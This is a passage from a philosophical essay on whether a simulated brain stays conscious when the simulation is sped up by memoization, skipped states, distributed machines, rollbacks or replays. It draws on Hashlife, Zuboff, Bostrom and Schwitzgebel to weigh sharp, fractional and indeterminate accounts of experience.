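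With k = 10, the square has 1,024 cells on each side, and the result is the central 512×512 square 256 steps later. The computer again combines thirteen smaller results, first nine and then four, but each now comes from a 512×512 square and needs thirteen results of its own. The division continues down to 4×4 squares. If the computer stored nothing, it would have to calculate results for 13^8, or about 816 million, of these 4×4 squares.

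It avoids most of that work by memoizing whole squares and reusing each stored result wherever the same pattern appears on the grid, at any point in the simulated history. A single lookup can then move the centre of a 1,024×1,024 square forward by 256 steps without producing the 255 states in between.

Rokicki (2006), in *An Algorithm for Compressing Space and Time*, reports using the method to run a pattern called the breeder for a trillion steps in less than a second, ending with more than 10^21 live cells. But Gosper warns that the method suits patterns that repeat a great deal in both structure and behaviour. A brain's activity probably never repeats exactly on any large scale, so the method would do little to speed up the first run of John Smith's simulation, except perhaps in the empty air around him. A second run from the same start could be almost instantaneous, because if the largest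 stored square (or cube, in three dimensions) covered his whole world, one lookup would take the simulation from its first state to its last.

Hashlife also computes events out of order. Two cells that are n cells apart can be up to n steps apart in simulated time. Gosper considered showing each result on a screen as soon as it was computed, but found the display incomprehensible. Time ran at different speeds in different places and sometimes seemed to run backwards, and a moving pattern could vanish and then reappear in several places at once. He instead let the viewer choose a place and a time, and had the computer work out whatever that view required. So at a given moment the computer's memory need not hold a complete state of the simulated brain, even though the program can produce any state on request.

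### Stored, merged and uncomputed states

A state can be missing from a run for three reasons. The computer may have computed it earlier and stored what follows from it. A program may have merged it with other states to reduce computation. Or a formula may give a later state directly, so that no machine ever computed the missing one.

Hashlife's jumps depend on earlier computation. They extend memoization from single steps to whole blocks of space and time, so anyone who thinks a memoized brain had its experience when the computer filled the table can say the same of a brain simulated with Hashlife. A commenter on *HashLife and Permutation City* takes this view and expects that much of the activity we think of as consciousness would go into creating the tables.

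Hashlife complicates matters because it computes in pieces. If a small patch of John Smith's brain briefly matches a patch of his neighbour's, the computer works out what happens next only once and uses the result for both men. The post imagines a city of emulated people whose owners want to save money. The computer begins by skipping steps inside each person, then stores predictable interactions between several people in the table. Eventually it computes no everyday conversation explicitly, and only the city's overall input and output remain. By then it is hard to say which earlier calculation was whose experience.

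Merging is more ordinary. Hashlife compresses space by storing a single record for all identical squares. An empty square 2^32 cells wide needs only 33 records, one for each size, because each square larger than one cell consists of four copies of the next size down. This compression leaves out no moments. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, can also combine two rules into one, or leave out a rule where applying it would make no difference.

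In *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, the computer scientist John Regehr points out that simulated people could not notice these changes, because a correct compiler preserves the meaning of the program. But programmers usually define that meaning by the program's effects on the outside world, such as what it prints or sends. A sealed simulation may have no such effects until it ends, so a compiler could remove any state that made no difference to the final output. If there were no output, it could remove the whole simulation. Regehr suggests, perhaps not entirely seriously, that we lack compilers that treat self-awareness as an effect they must preserve. He has found a real gap in the reassurance, because proving that a compiler preserves output does not prove that it preserves experience.

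The three-unit network shows how a formula can skip a state that nobody has computed. If we substitute the update rule into itself, we get a rule for two steps:

- a'' = b' XOR c' = a XOR b
- b'' = a' = b XOR c
- c'' = b' = a

From 100, the two-step rule gives 101 directly, without passing through 010. It also responds correctly to disturbances. If a technician flips unit b in state 100, the two-step rule takes 110 to 011, the same state the ordinary rule reaches after passing through 111.

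Such a short jump loses little, because every value in the skipped state also appears in the state before or after it. Longer jumps are more drastic. Substituting the two-step rule into itself gives a four-step rule, then an eight-step rule, and so on. We can jump even further with this network because it returns to its starting state every seven steps. Since 999,999 is a multiple of seven, the state a million steps after 100 is the same as the state one step after it, which is 010. We can work this out without computing any of the 999,999 states in between.

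The shortcut works because the rule is linear. Flipping one input of an XOR flips its output, whatever the other input is. When we substitute the rule into itself, repeated terms cancel, so after any number of steps each unit is the XOR of some of the three starting values. In a network of 300 such units, each unit's formula would never need more than 300 terms.

An AND, however, gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so flipping one input changes the output only if the other is 1. Substituting such a rule into itself produces products of products, and the formula for one of 300 units could need as many as 2^300 terms. The Game of Life is also nonlinear, since one more live neighbour can bring a cell to life, leave it unchanged or kill it. So are neurons, which generally fire only when their combined input passes a threshold.

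Some nonlinear systems have shortcuts. If every cell on a grid is dead, we know what comes next. But for complicated patterns we usually have to run the simulation. Gosper describes a moving pattern that seemed to leave a permanent trail of debris. He thought that probably only an experiment could settle whether it would go on forever, and the trail took about 2,000 steps to become regular. A few similar patterns kept going for several hundred steps and then fell apart. Nobody has found a formula for predicting what a brain will be doing in ten seconds without working through the states in between.

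### From Hashlife to the end of the world

Regehr suggests that some simulated universes might provably run down to a known, lifeless state. The operators could then replace the starting state with the final one in a single step. He considers the difference between this and Hashlife "only a matter of degree". So either Hashlife is already unsuitable for simulating conscious people, or perhaps nobody needs to run the simulation at all.

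He is right that the length of the jump is a matter of degree, since Hashlife works the same way at every size. But a Hashlife computer must work through what happens in between before it can store a jump, while predicting the lifeless end requires no such work. Two universes could both end as an empty grid, even if people lived in the first for a thousand years and the second never contained anyone. An operator who knows only that both will end up empty makes the same jump in each case, so the jump cannot give the people in the first universe their experiences.

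One commenter on the essay suggests that a death has been simulated if the program gives us information about it or we could in theory retrieve that information. Hashlife seems to pass this test because it can show us any intermediate moment. But anyone who keeps the starting state and the update rule could also retrieve every moment by running the simulation later. The test separates Hashlife from this case only if the information must already exist somewhere in the machine. Regehr replied that he doesn't believe observing a simulation makes it real, though he agreed that the idea belonged on his list of possible answers.

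The physicist Anthony Aguirre has turned the formula version into a story, *A Simulacrum of Revenge*. A djinn wants a human enemy to suffer over and over, and believes that simulating the suffering is as good as causing it. It simulates the man and his surroundings using quantum mechanics, one short timestep at a time. This is exhausting, so the djinn looks for a quicker method.

Quantum mechanics provides one, because its basic equation is linear. The djinn can write the starting state as a sum of states with definite energies, each multiplied by a complex number. If the weights are c_n, the energies E_n and the energy states |n⟩, then the state at time t is:

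ψ(t) = Σ c_n e^(−iE_n t/ħ) |n⟩

Here ħ is a constant of nature. As time passes, each complex number only rotates at its own steady rate. The djinn can therefore pick any moment, work out how far each number has turned, and add up the results. Finding the energy states, a calculation called diagonalisation, is the difficult part. The shortcut also requires a vast number of them, since even 300 two-valued quantum parts have 2^300 possible energy states, and a man has far more parts than that.

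The djinn then worries about skipping timesteps. If it computes only one in ten, does the man suffer a tenth as much? If it computes just one, in which he remembers suffering, does that count, and could anyone experience anything in a single timestep? Perhaps the suffering occurs during the diagonalisation, but that only describes the same state in different coordinates. So perhaps the suffering already exists once the djinn has chosen the starting state and the equation. In that case, merely imagining a happy version of the man might create a great deal of happiness, which the djinn finds hard to believe.

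There are two ways to produce only one timestep in ten. In the three-unit network, we could derive a ten-step rule and apply it to each new state in turn. If a technician flipped a unit at step 10, the state at step 20 would change. The djinn instead works out each state directly from the starting state, so a change at step 10 would not affect the state at step 20. In this respect its states resemble the frames of a replay, although it has never made a recording.

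Both procedures leave the man with complete memories. At step 20 he may remember a stab of pain from step 15, even though nobody computed step 15. Either that pain never occurred, or pain can occur at a step nobody computed. Neither possibility gives much support to the view that a tenth of the timesteps would contain a tenth of the suffering.

### The length of an experienced moment

Skipping might make no difference if the gaps are too short to notice. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* uses a timestep of a tenth of a millisecond. The psychologist Ernst Pöppel estimated that the brain treats events within about 30 milliseconds of each other as part of one moment, and the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet argued that we become aware of a touch on the skin only after about half a second of brain activity. Pöppel's moment would contain about 300 timesteps, and Libet's half-second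 about 5,000.

A Hashlife jump with k = 10 covers 25.6 milliseconds of simulated time, slightly less than Pöppel's moment, and one with k = 11 covers 51.2. *HashLife and Permutation City* describes a table that takes a person's sensory input and memory every tenth of a second and returns their new memory and the signals to their muscles. Each lookup covers 1,000 timesteps, or more than three of Pöppel's moments.

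These estimates are about what people can tell apart or report, and they don't show that activity within a moment is dispensable. We can't hear the separate vibrations of a violin string, but without them there is no note. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, or ten timesteps. If the computer produces only one state in every 300, most impulses will begin and end between computed states, though later states will still show their effects. Whether this matters depends on whether the experience consists in the impulses themselves or in some slower pattern, and timing experiments of this sort can't settle that.

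On the other hand, even the first run has gaps. A living brain changes continuously, while the simulation leaves out what would happen between timesteps. Someone who accepts that the first run is conscious already accepts gaps of a tenth of a millisecond. If the operators had a formula or a stored result for longer jumps, they could double the gap without altering any of the states they kept. After twelve doublings, the gap would be about 0.41 seconds.

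As more states are skipped, Pöppel's moment would eventually contain only one computed state, and then usually none. Anyone who thinks an experience needs several computed states in succession can say that skipping ends the experience at around that point. This gives a reason to place the loss in one region of the series, but not at an exact number of milliseconds.

### Machines that exchange messages

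The operators can also split the simulation across several machines. In an ordinary distributed simulation, each machine computes one part of the grid and sends the values at its edges to the machines computing the neighbouring parts.

Suppose we put each unit of the three-unit network on its own machine, so far apart that each message takes a day. At every step, b's machine would send its value to the other two, a's machine would send its value to b's, and c's machine would send its value to a's. The network would take a week to go through its seven states, but the states would be the same. If a technician flipped b on Wednesday, that would change the values of a and c on Thursday. A brain simulated this way might take centuries to feel a pinprick, but every part of it would still affect the others.

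Suppose the operators record the seven states, put each on a separate hard drive, and send the drives to different countries. The drives exchange no messages, so if the technician alters the third state, the fourth stays the same. The forum essay imagines moving the frames of a recorded mind further apart, eventually to different galaxies, and asks when the mind would stop being a mind. Each extra kilometre seems irrelevant, and I think it is irrelevant to the record but not to the live simulation. Moving the working machines apart slows every later step, and cutting a cable stops some steps altogether. Moving the drives has no such effect, because the recorded states already had no effect on one another.

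Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, argues that a closed simulation has the same internal relationships however the computer runs it. The machine can be fast or slow, stop and start, keep its data as charges on chips or marks on a tape, and pack the data together or spread it widely. The operators could also interrupt the simulation and continue it on a different computer. In all these cases, each state can still depend on the one before. Moravec also allows the machine to carry out its steps in a scrambled order, but a live simulation can change the order of two events only if neither depends on the other. To produce Tuesday's brain state before Monday's, the operators need a recording, or a shortcut like the djinn's.

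### Running ahead and rolling back

Machines that wait for each other's messages waste a lot of time. Jefferson's *Virtual Time* (1985) describes a way to avoid the waiting, called Time Warp. An earlier version appeared in Jefferson and Sovizral's *Fast Concurrent Simulation Using the Time Warp Mechanism, Part I* (1982). Every message carries the simulated time at which it should take effect. Each machine processes the messages it already has, assuming that none with an earlier time will arrive. If one does, the machine goes back to that earlier time and redoes the work from there.

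In Jefferson's example, a process has reached time 162 when a message arrives for time 135. The machine restores the last state it saved before 135 and discards the later ones. But the process may have sent messages it should not have. The machine sends an "antimessage" for each of these, which is an identical copy with the opposite sign. A message and its antimessage cancel each other when they meet. If the receiving process has already acted on the original, it rolls back too.

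Suppose one machine simulates John Smith in his kitchen and another simulates the hall. The kitchen machine runs ahead to 162 seconds, and John burns his hand on the stove at 150 seconds. Then a late message arrives from the hall, where the doorbell rang at 135 seconds. The kitchen machine rolls back and continues with the bell included. If John ignores the bell and burns his hand again, the machine has computed the burn twice. If he goes to the door and never touches the stove, the machine has computed a burn and then cancelled it.

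Time Warp sets no limit on how far a machine may run ahead, so, as Regehr saw, a very late message could undo years of simulated life. A person might die, stay dead for some time, and then be alive again after a rollback, perhaps without dying the second time. The person would remember none of it, because all of the person's memories are part of the state that the machine restores.

One possible answer on Regehr's list is that effects like these are microscopic from the simulated person's point of view, so they can't matter. This might work for a Hashlife jump of a few timesteps, but it can't work for years of cancelled life.

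The cancellation also gives us little reason to deny that John felt the first burn. The machine computed each state from the one before, and it would have responded correctly if anyone had interfered. The burn therefore meets the same standards that made the original run a plausible case of consciousness. People given a drug that makes them forget a painful operation may still have been in pain during it, and deleting John's memory seems no different.

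The better objection is that the burn never belonged to a consistent world. In the final history, the bell rang at 135 and John went to the door, so he never burned his hand. This matters only if experience requires a complete simulated world and not just a simulated brain, in which case the cancelled burn may not count. The problem is more serious when the operators divide the brain itself between machines, because one half may have reached 162 while the other is still at 135. The two halves would be exchanging messages and correcting each other, but at that instant the machines would not hold the state of John's whole brain at any one simulated time.

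How often this happens depends on the program. Jefferson and Barnes (2017) describe a simulator that normally runs ahead but switches to a cautious method whenever it has enough information about what is coming. Two operators could therefore end up with exactly the same history of John's life, even though one run included many cancelled burns and the other had none.

### Zuboff's scattered brain

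In *The Story of a Brain*, Zuboff imagines doing to a living brain what the operators do to a simulation. A disease is destroying a young man's whole body except his nervous system. His scientist friends keep his brain in a nutrient bath and use electrodes to produce the patterns of firing that would accompany pleasant experiences. They believe that the pattern of neural activity determines what he experiences, so that if his brain fires as it would beside a frozen pond, he will experience being there.

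One night a drunken watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain in two. The scientists plan to join the halves with tiny wires so that every impulse can still cross between them. Their colleague Cassander asks whether the halves might need to be next to each other for the man to have a single experience. The others reply that the halves couldn't "know" that wires connected them. A practical problem stops the plan, because wires or radio would delay the impulses slightly and upset their timing.

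The scientists then fit each half with a programmed cartridge that plays the impulses the other half would have sent. The timing is now perfect, and they can keep the halves in laboratories on opposite sides of town. But the cartridges end causal contact between the halves. A change in the left half no longer alters what the right half receives, as it would have with wires or radio. Cassander notices and asks whether they have removed something essential to the experience, but his colleagues give him much the same answer as before.

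After that, the scientists see no need to run the two halves at the same time, so one laboratory can play its half of an experience on Monday and the other on Tuesday. They also stop worrying about which way the halves face. Over the next ten centuries, people divide the brain again and again so that more of them can take part, until each neuron has its own bath, its own cartridge and its own attendant. At the first division, neurons within each half still acted on each other. Now none of them does. (The attendants have gone back to firing the neurons in the right order, though without much thought about why.)

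Two men, both called Spoilar, bring the project to an end. One realises that a neuron can stand in for any other of the same type, so a single neuron of each type, firing once, should be enough for every possible experience. The other realises that the attendants' heads already contain all the firings that any experience requires. If the scattered firings are enough, any experience could be occurring anywhere, including the experiences that persuaded people to believe in brains and neurons. Spoilar concludes that the theory undermines itself unless Cassander was right, at least to some extent.

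The scientists repeatedly argue that a neuron couldn't know that anything had changed, but this argument is weaker than it looks, because a neuron in an ordinary head doesn't know anything either. They also say that if they attached a mouth to the brain, the man would tell them how much he was enjoying himself. But suppose the left half controls the mouth and receives the right half's signals from a cartridge. The left half would produce the same report even if the right half had died the week before, so the report can't show that the two halves still share one experience.

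In reflections printed with *The Story of a Brain*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter ask where the cartridges get their contents. They imagine that strikes close every television station and a company sends out cartridges that generate ten channels of realistic programmes. Inventing all those programmes from nothing would be practically impossible, and they argue that only the real world contains enough information. This is a good objection to a cartridge that invents a lifetime of signals, but it has little force against a replayed simulation, because the first run supplies the signals.

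They also ask whether, by Zuboff's reasoning, we could print the alphabet once and stop publishing books. The comparison works well against Spoilar's single neuron of each type, because an experience surely depends on how the firings are arranged, not only on which types occur. It doesn't work against the earlier change from radio to cartridges, which keeps the arrangement and removes only the causal contact.

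Zuboff's scientists switched to cartridges because living neurons can't be paused until delayed signals arrive. The operators of a simulation can pause one half of the brain until the other half's message arrives, and the simulated person will notice nothing. They can therefore spread the brain as widely as they like without cartridges.

### Which changes break the link between states

We can compare these changes by asking what happens if a technician alters one of the machine's states. If the next state then differs as the update rule requires, it still depends on the state before it.

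| Change | Does the next state respond? | What happens to the states in between? |
|---|---|---|
| Hashlife lookup | Yes; if the altered pattern is new, the computer works it out | The computer worked through them earlier, in pieces |
| Correct merging of steps | Yes, at every state the program keeps | The program combines their effects |
| Two-step rule, applied repeatedly | Yes | Nobody computes them |
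| The djinn's formula, always applied to the start | No | Nobody computes them |
| Jump to a known final state | No state follows | Nobody computes them |
| Separate machines that exchange messages | Yes, after a delay | The machines compute them all |
| Time Warp | Yes, including in stretches that it later cancels | The machines compute them all, some more than once |
| Two half-brains with cartridges | Only within the altered half | Both halves go through their usual activity |
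| One cartridge for each neuron | No | Each neuron fires on cue |
| Recorded states on separate drives | No | The drives hold every recorded state |

Skipping states is therefore a separate change from breaking the link between them. The two-step rule skips half the states but keeps the link. It is also possible to store every state on a set of drives with no link between them. Distance alone doesn't break the link, since machines in different galaxies could still run a brain together, though very slowly.

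The operators can also break the link gradually. They could connect two halves of a simulated brain by radio and let a cartridge supply one of the millions of impulses that cross between them, then two, then three. Each substituted impulse would arrive at the right moment and have its usual effect. After the last substitution neither half would influence the other, but for most of the series they would still partly influence each other.

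## The view that consciousness fades or becomes indeterminate

If a man's experience depends on how the two halves of his brain influence each other, it is natural to suppose that he loses it gradually as a recording replaces more of the signals between them. Gradualists think something like this happens along the whole series from an ordinary run to a replay. On their view, someone is in pain in the ordinary run and nobody is in the replay, but no single conversion makes the difference.

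### Why a sharp line seems arbitrary

The operators could make each change far smaller than one of the 100,000 conversions. The recording contains 1.2 × 10^19 bytes, and the computer could load any number of them while it calculated the rest. If there is a sharp line somewhere in this longer series, then copying one particular byte from a disk, instead of calculating the same byte, determines whether a man is in pain or has no experience at all. Programmers make choices like that for speed or convenience, and it is hard to believe that anyone's pain depends on one of them.

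The philosopher David Chalmers considers a similar line in an argument about replacing a brain's neurons with silicon chips. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) reports that Chalmers rejects the line because it would be arbitrary wherever it was drawn, and because the laws of nature would have to contain a sudden jump unlike any we know of.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, point out that outside quantum physics, even sudden changes in nature, such as water freezing or an overloaded beam snapping, have intermediate stages when examined closely enough. They also stress that a believer in sharp lines must claim that no possible way of changing from unconscious to conscious passes through even one unclear case, not just that most such changes are sudden. The operators of the simulation can try many ways of making the change, since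 they can convert it by step, by neuron or by byte, in any order.

Most scientific theories of consciousness also seem to allow unclear cases. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" in the brain makes it available to many processes, such as memory, planning and speech. Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask whether it is enough for information to reach 85 percent of these processes, or 51.578103 percent, or just two of them. The theory gives no exact number. They mention one exception, integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a mathematical measure of how far a system works as a whole. This theory always gives a whole number of conscious subjects, but it has the drawback that a tiny change in structure can make an enormous difference to that number.

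Someone who believes in a sharp boundary could reply that gradual causes often have all-or-nothing results. In an election, votes accumulate one at a time, but a single vote can change the winner because a rule makes the halfway point matter. A defender of the boundary needs a similar rule for experience, and a reason to think it is the right one.

### Less experience, or no definite answer

Gradualists disagree about what lies in the middle of the series. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine that a workspace of size 1,000 contains no conscious subject and a workspace of size 2,000 contains exactly one subject. A workspace of size 1,500 might then contain half a subject, or there might be no fact about whether it contains a subject. These possibilities are independent, because an answer of exactly 0.3589 subjects would be fractional but determinate.

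"Less experience" is also ambiguous. It could mean that John Smith's pain becomes milder along the series, as it would if he took a painkiller, or that there is less pain even though it feels just as bad as before. One philosopher has given a careful argument for the second possibility, although it sounds like a contradiction.

### Dividing a computer in two

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state produce two experiences that feel the same, a view he calls Duplication, or a single experience, which he calls Unification. He could find only one explicit defender of Unification, Arnold Zuboff, who also wrote the story of the scattered brain.

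Bostrom's first argument for Duplication is moral. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain creates no additional pain, so suffering is no reason to object to making the copy. Bostrom adds that the universe is quite likely infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere. Unification would then imply that every possible pain exists whatever we do, so nobody can cause or prevent any.

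He also argues that Unification would undermine scientific evidence. Radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, a few observers will mistakenly measure 3.1 kelvin. We normally trust our reading because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. But if identical experiences count only once, the wrong readings are as numerous as the right ones.

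Unification also makes whether your brain produces experience depend on events in other galaxies. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that has never occurred elsewhere, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a state that has occurred elsewhere.

The argument from an infinite universe is weaker than it looks, because adding one pain to an infinite number doesn't increase the total even if Duplication is true. But someone who accepts Duplication can at least say that there is a pain here that would not otherwise have existed. The other arguments are harder for a defender of Unification to answer.

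If one brain can become two, one experience must become two at some stage. To find that stage, Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind and its surroundings. We draw an imaginary line lengthwise through every wire and component. Then we slide a thin sheet of insulation along the line and move the two halves far apart. Each half is now a complete computer running the same program.

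Drawing an imaginary line changes nothing, and moving two separate computers further apart shouldn't matter either, so the second experience must arise when the insulation is added. But no current was crossing the line, so the insulation affects only what would happen if something blocked the upper half of a wire. It would stop the current from flowing around the obstacle through the lower half. Bostrom concludes that something like counterfactual structure helps to determine how many minds there are.

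One way to insert the insulation gradually is to insulate one component at a time. The first few changes produce short doubled sections whose signals soon rejoin. A single doubled logic gate is far too simple to have an experience of its own, but the doubled section eventually grows large enough to produce a fragment of experience by itself. There is then one complete experience and a second copy of part of it.

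Alternatively, we could insulate every component at once with a sheet so thin that signals often leak through, and then make it thicker. Every part of the computer is equally divided, so we can't say that one fragment of the experience has a copy and another doesn't. Bostrom wonders whether there might at some point be 1.78 experiences, all exactly alike.

### A mind made of unreliable parts

The same question arises for a single computer. Bostrom describes an inherently random AND gate that gives the right output with probability 0.99. A computer made of such gates will usually make errors, but by luck it might go through exactly the same states as a perfect computer.

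Suppose we build the three-unit network from parts like these, each right 99 percent of the time. One trip through its seven states requires 21 new values, and the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^21, or about 81 percent. If each part is right only half the time, the chance falls to about one in two million. For 300 units running for 100,000 steps, even the 99 percent parts would succeed only about once in 10^131,000 attempts. Nobody will ever see a brain simulation succeed this way, but the thought experiment requires only that success be possible.

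The 81 percent is the chance of a perfect run and doesn't measure how much experience such a run contains. To examine the amount of experience, Bostrom considers lucky runs on a series of computers with less and less reliable gates. The first computer definitely performs the computation, while the last, whose gates ignore their inputs, definitely doesn't, although it goes through the same states. In each computer, all the gates are equally unreliable, so no part of the experience should disappear before the rest. Bostrom also thinks it implausible that all of it vanishes at some exact level of unreliability.

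He concludes that the amount of experience falls smoothly, and that a computer could produce, for example, 0.85 of an experience. He gives no formula, but if the amount fell linearly from 1 with perfect gates to 0 with coin tosses, gates that were right 92.5 percent of the time would produce 0.85.

This fraction of a pain would feel exactly as bad as a whole one. Bostrom says there is less pain in the same sense as when one person suffers instead of two. He acknowledges that we could instead say it is indeterminate whether the computer performs the computation. In that case, he would use fractions to refine the concept of a mind, which is too imprecise for cases like these.

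Bostrom's argument for fractional experience doesn't show that a half-loaded replay contains half an experience, because at each step there is a definite fact about whether the computer applied the rule. He distinguishes between gates that are random by nature and ordinary gates that a separate device sometimes disables. If a disabled gate gives the right value by accident, he thinks the computer has merely imitated the computation. Loading a state is more like disabling a gate, except that the right value comes from a recording instead of luck.

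Taken strictly, Bostrom's verdict on disabled gates implies that a single harmless failure would mean the computer never performed the computation, so John's pain would disappear at the first conversion. Bostrom could avoid this by treating the working stretches as he treats the doubled sections of wire, and attributing to each the experience it would produce on its own. A half-loaded run would then contain complete fragments of pain with gaps between them. That loss is gradual, but it is unrelated to the fractional view, on which a run could produce 0.85 of a mind. To test that view, the operators would have to calculate every state on worse and worse hardware and keep only the runs that happened to match the first.

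### Three runs and a majority vote

Aaronson imagines a computer that, as ordinary error correction, runs a simulation of your brain three times and accepts whatever result at least two runs agree on. He asks whether this creates three copies of your consciousness, and whether it matters if the runs take place on different planets or in different centuries.

Bostrom's reasoning suggests that the number of experiences depends on when the machines vote. If they compare only their final results, there are three independent runs, and Duplication implies three experiences, wherever and whenever the runs occur. If they vote on every value at every step, and all continue from the winning value, they resemble the doubled gates whose signals rejoin immediately, so there is only one experience.

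The three-unit network shows how the timing of votes matters. Suppose all three machines start from 100, and at the first step one of them wrongly sets unit a to 1, so it holds 110 while the others hold 010. If they vote at every step, the error is corrected at once. If they vote only after seven steps, the faulty machine passes through 111, 011, 001, 100 and 010 to 101, while the others return to 100. The faulty machine loses the vote, but by then it has followed a different history for six steps. In John Smith's case, that history might include a pain that the other two machines never produced, much like the burn that Time Warp cancels.

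Between these extremes, the machines could vote once every 5,000 steps, or every half second of simulated time. Each machine would then run alone long enough to have an experience of its own, or at least a fragment of one. This seems very unlikely if they vote every ten steps, or once a millisecond. The number of experiences must therefore rise from one to three as the votes become less frequent, and a gradualist will say it rises without a jump.

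In a run with no errors, however, every vote is unanimous and changes nothing. The three machines go through the same states whether they vote constantly or only at the end. If there is one pain when they vote constantly and three when they vote only at the end, the difference comes entirely from corrections the machines would have made if an error had occurred. The copper wires have the same consequence, and anyone who finds it incredible has a reason to doubt Bostrom's way of counting minds.

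Aaronson also asks whether the redundancy in your brain might be producing several copies of you. On Bostrom's account, it probably isn't. Neighbouring neurons may do much the same work, but as long as their signals soon recombine, no large enough part of the brain stays duplicated for long enough to have its own experience.

### Counting repeated runs

The answers matter morally if more experience means more suffering. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively proposes that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, other things being equal. If so, torturers who simulate John Smith's ten seconds of agony a thousand times cause a thousand times as much suffering as those who do it once, even though he never remembers an earlier run. Bostrom and Shulman think slower hardware adds no experience, because the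 amount depends on the computation and not on how long it takes.

Their proposition applies to independent runs that perform the computation, so it's unclear whether it covers caching. A complete replay may not perform the computation, and a fully memoized run isn't obviously independent, because it gets all its results from an earlier run. Someone could accept that each independent rerun adds as much harm as the first run and still think that replaying a recording adds none.

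Bostrom and Shulman also list "implementation robustness", or how unambiguously a machine performs a computation, among the things that might affect the amount of experience. They distinguish this from differences in quality, such as between an alert human and a drowsy mouse, or between strong and weak pain. Combining this with Bostrom's fractions has strange moral consequences. Suppose an unreliable machine produces 0.3 of an experience each time it runs. Ten lucky runs would then contain three units of pain, more than the two units in two runs on a reliable machine. A torturer who had to run the simulation once could also reduce the amount of suffering by choosing the less reliable machine, even though John's pain would feel no better.

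Bostrom can reply that there is less agony when one person suffers than when two do, even though it feels no better to the one. An onlooker can coherently count harm this way. It helps John less, because he wants to know what to expect, and every pain he might have would feel the same to him.

### Borderline experience

Gradualists who prefer indeterminacy can avoid fractions. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is the best-known recent defender of this view, and he and Nelson argue for it by elimination.

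They start with something that has no brain, such as a fertilised egg, and gradually change it into something that is clearly conscious, such as a newborn child. Either it was conscious all along, it never becomes conscious, it becomes conscious suddenly, or there is no sharp change. The first option, if applied to every such series, implies that even arbitrary collections of particles have experiences, and the second implies that nothing is conscious. Schwitzgebel and Nelson set both aside and reject sudden change for the reasons already given, which leaves only the last option.

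The argument is good for eggs and children, but it is weaker for a replay. Someone can believe that the person is conscious throughout the replay series without believing that rocks are conscious, because a recording of a brain is very different from a rock. Someone can also deny that any of the runs is conscious without denying that people are. The argument by elimination leads to indeterminacy only if we already agree that the first run was conscious and the complete replay isn't.

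In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel explains why borderline cases of consciousness might be rare in people but common elsewhere. In the version of global workspace theory that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene defends, information either "ignites" and reaches all the processes that use the workspace, or reaches none of them. Borderline cases would then be rare, just as it is rarely unclear whether a basketball has gone through the hoop. But a machine with a different design might often produce half-ignitions.

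In a half-loaded run of John's brain, every brain state is the same as in the first run, so the states always show complete ignition. Information about the pain appears in his memory and speech on time. But it is unclear whether the workspace made the information available there or the computer only copied it from a disk. In many of these runs, the workspace would make some of the information available and the recording would supply the rest. If consciousness depends on the workspace making information available, there may be no definite answer to whether John is in pain.

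### Is the light on or off?

Many people cannot make sense of borderline experience. We can imagine a person's visual field shrinking to a grey dot that then vanishes, but the dot is definitely there until it does. A review of Michael Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* makes the same point by noting that a dim light is still definitely a light. The reviewer adds that our inability to decide whether an earthworm is conscious might reflect the limits of our knowledge rather than any indeterminacy in the worm's consciousness.

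Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, accepts that experience can be more or less intense, but denies that it can ever be unclear whether something has any. He also accepts that sometimes there is no clear answer to whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle. The claim about the replay series concerned pain, so it might be vague which conversion ends John's pain, even if an exact conversion ends his last experience of any kind.

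Simon builds on an argument by the philosopher Michael Antony. As Simon interprets it, a concept is vague only if it provides something whose variation explains why a case is clear or unclear. For baldness, this is the amount of hair, but the concept of consciousness seems to provide nothing comparable. Simon finds this requirement too strong as it stands. He notes an objection that it might prevent even "bald" from being vague, and points out that functional complexity could perhaps be what varies in the case of consciousness.

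His own argument starts from a different requirement, that every borderline case must have a description from which a competent speaker could see why it is borderline. If someone earns about $200,000 a year, we can see why it is unclear, in some contexts, whether to call them rich. Simon then appeals to philosophers' zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically just like conscious people but have no experience. If we can conceive of a zombie that fits a description, we can't tell from that description that a case is borderline, because it also fits something that is definitely not conscious. Simon argues that no other sort of description will work either and concludes that there are no borderline cases of consciousness.

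Simon has identified a real difference between experience and baldness, and it shows up in the replay. We know everything about a run in which the computer loads every other state, including where each byte came from. But that knowledge doesn't let us see that the run is a borderline case of experience, in the way we can see that a man with thinning hair is a borderline case of baldness.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that critics are asking for something impossible. When we try to imagine a borderline experience, we try to imagine what it is definitely like to have one, but a borderline case by definition isn't definitely like anything. They suggest that creatures often in such states might have a word for them, perhaps "mizzy", and might remember them in a mizzy way, though even these creatures could not form a clear picture of being mizzy.

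This removes the objection that we can't imagine such cases, but it doesn't give the kind of description Simon wants. A functionalist has a better answer. If being conscious consists in performing a computation, and it can be vague whether a machine performs one, then it can be vague whether the machine is conscious, whether or not we can see this from our concept of experience. Simon recognises that his conclusion is a problem for anyone who thinks consciousness is part of a natural world that varies gradually. The leading theories all use vague terms, so if he is right, each is at best approximately correct. Anyone who grants on functionalist grounds that the first run was conscious will also find his conclusion hard to accept.

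### Drowsiness and sleep

*The Negative Semantic Argument* points out that it can definitely be like something to be only partly awake, so falling asleep is not necessarily an example of borderline consciousness. A patient going under an anaesthetic is neither fully awake nor fully unconscious, but still hears muffled voices and loses track of the conversation, and these are experiences.

Bostrom describes falling asleep as a series of changes in the quality of experience. Awareness breaks into fragments, which become shorter, rarer and more diffuse until there are none. At each stage before the end, the person definitely has some experience, though less than before. He therefore doesn't use sleep as evidence for fractional minds.

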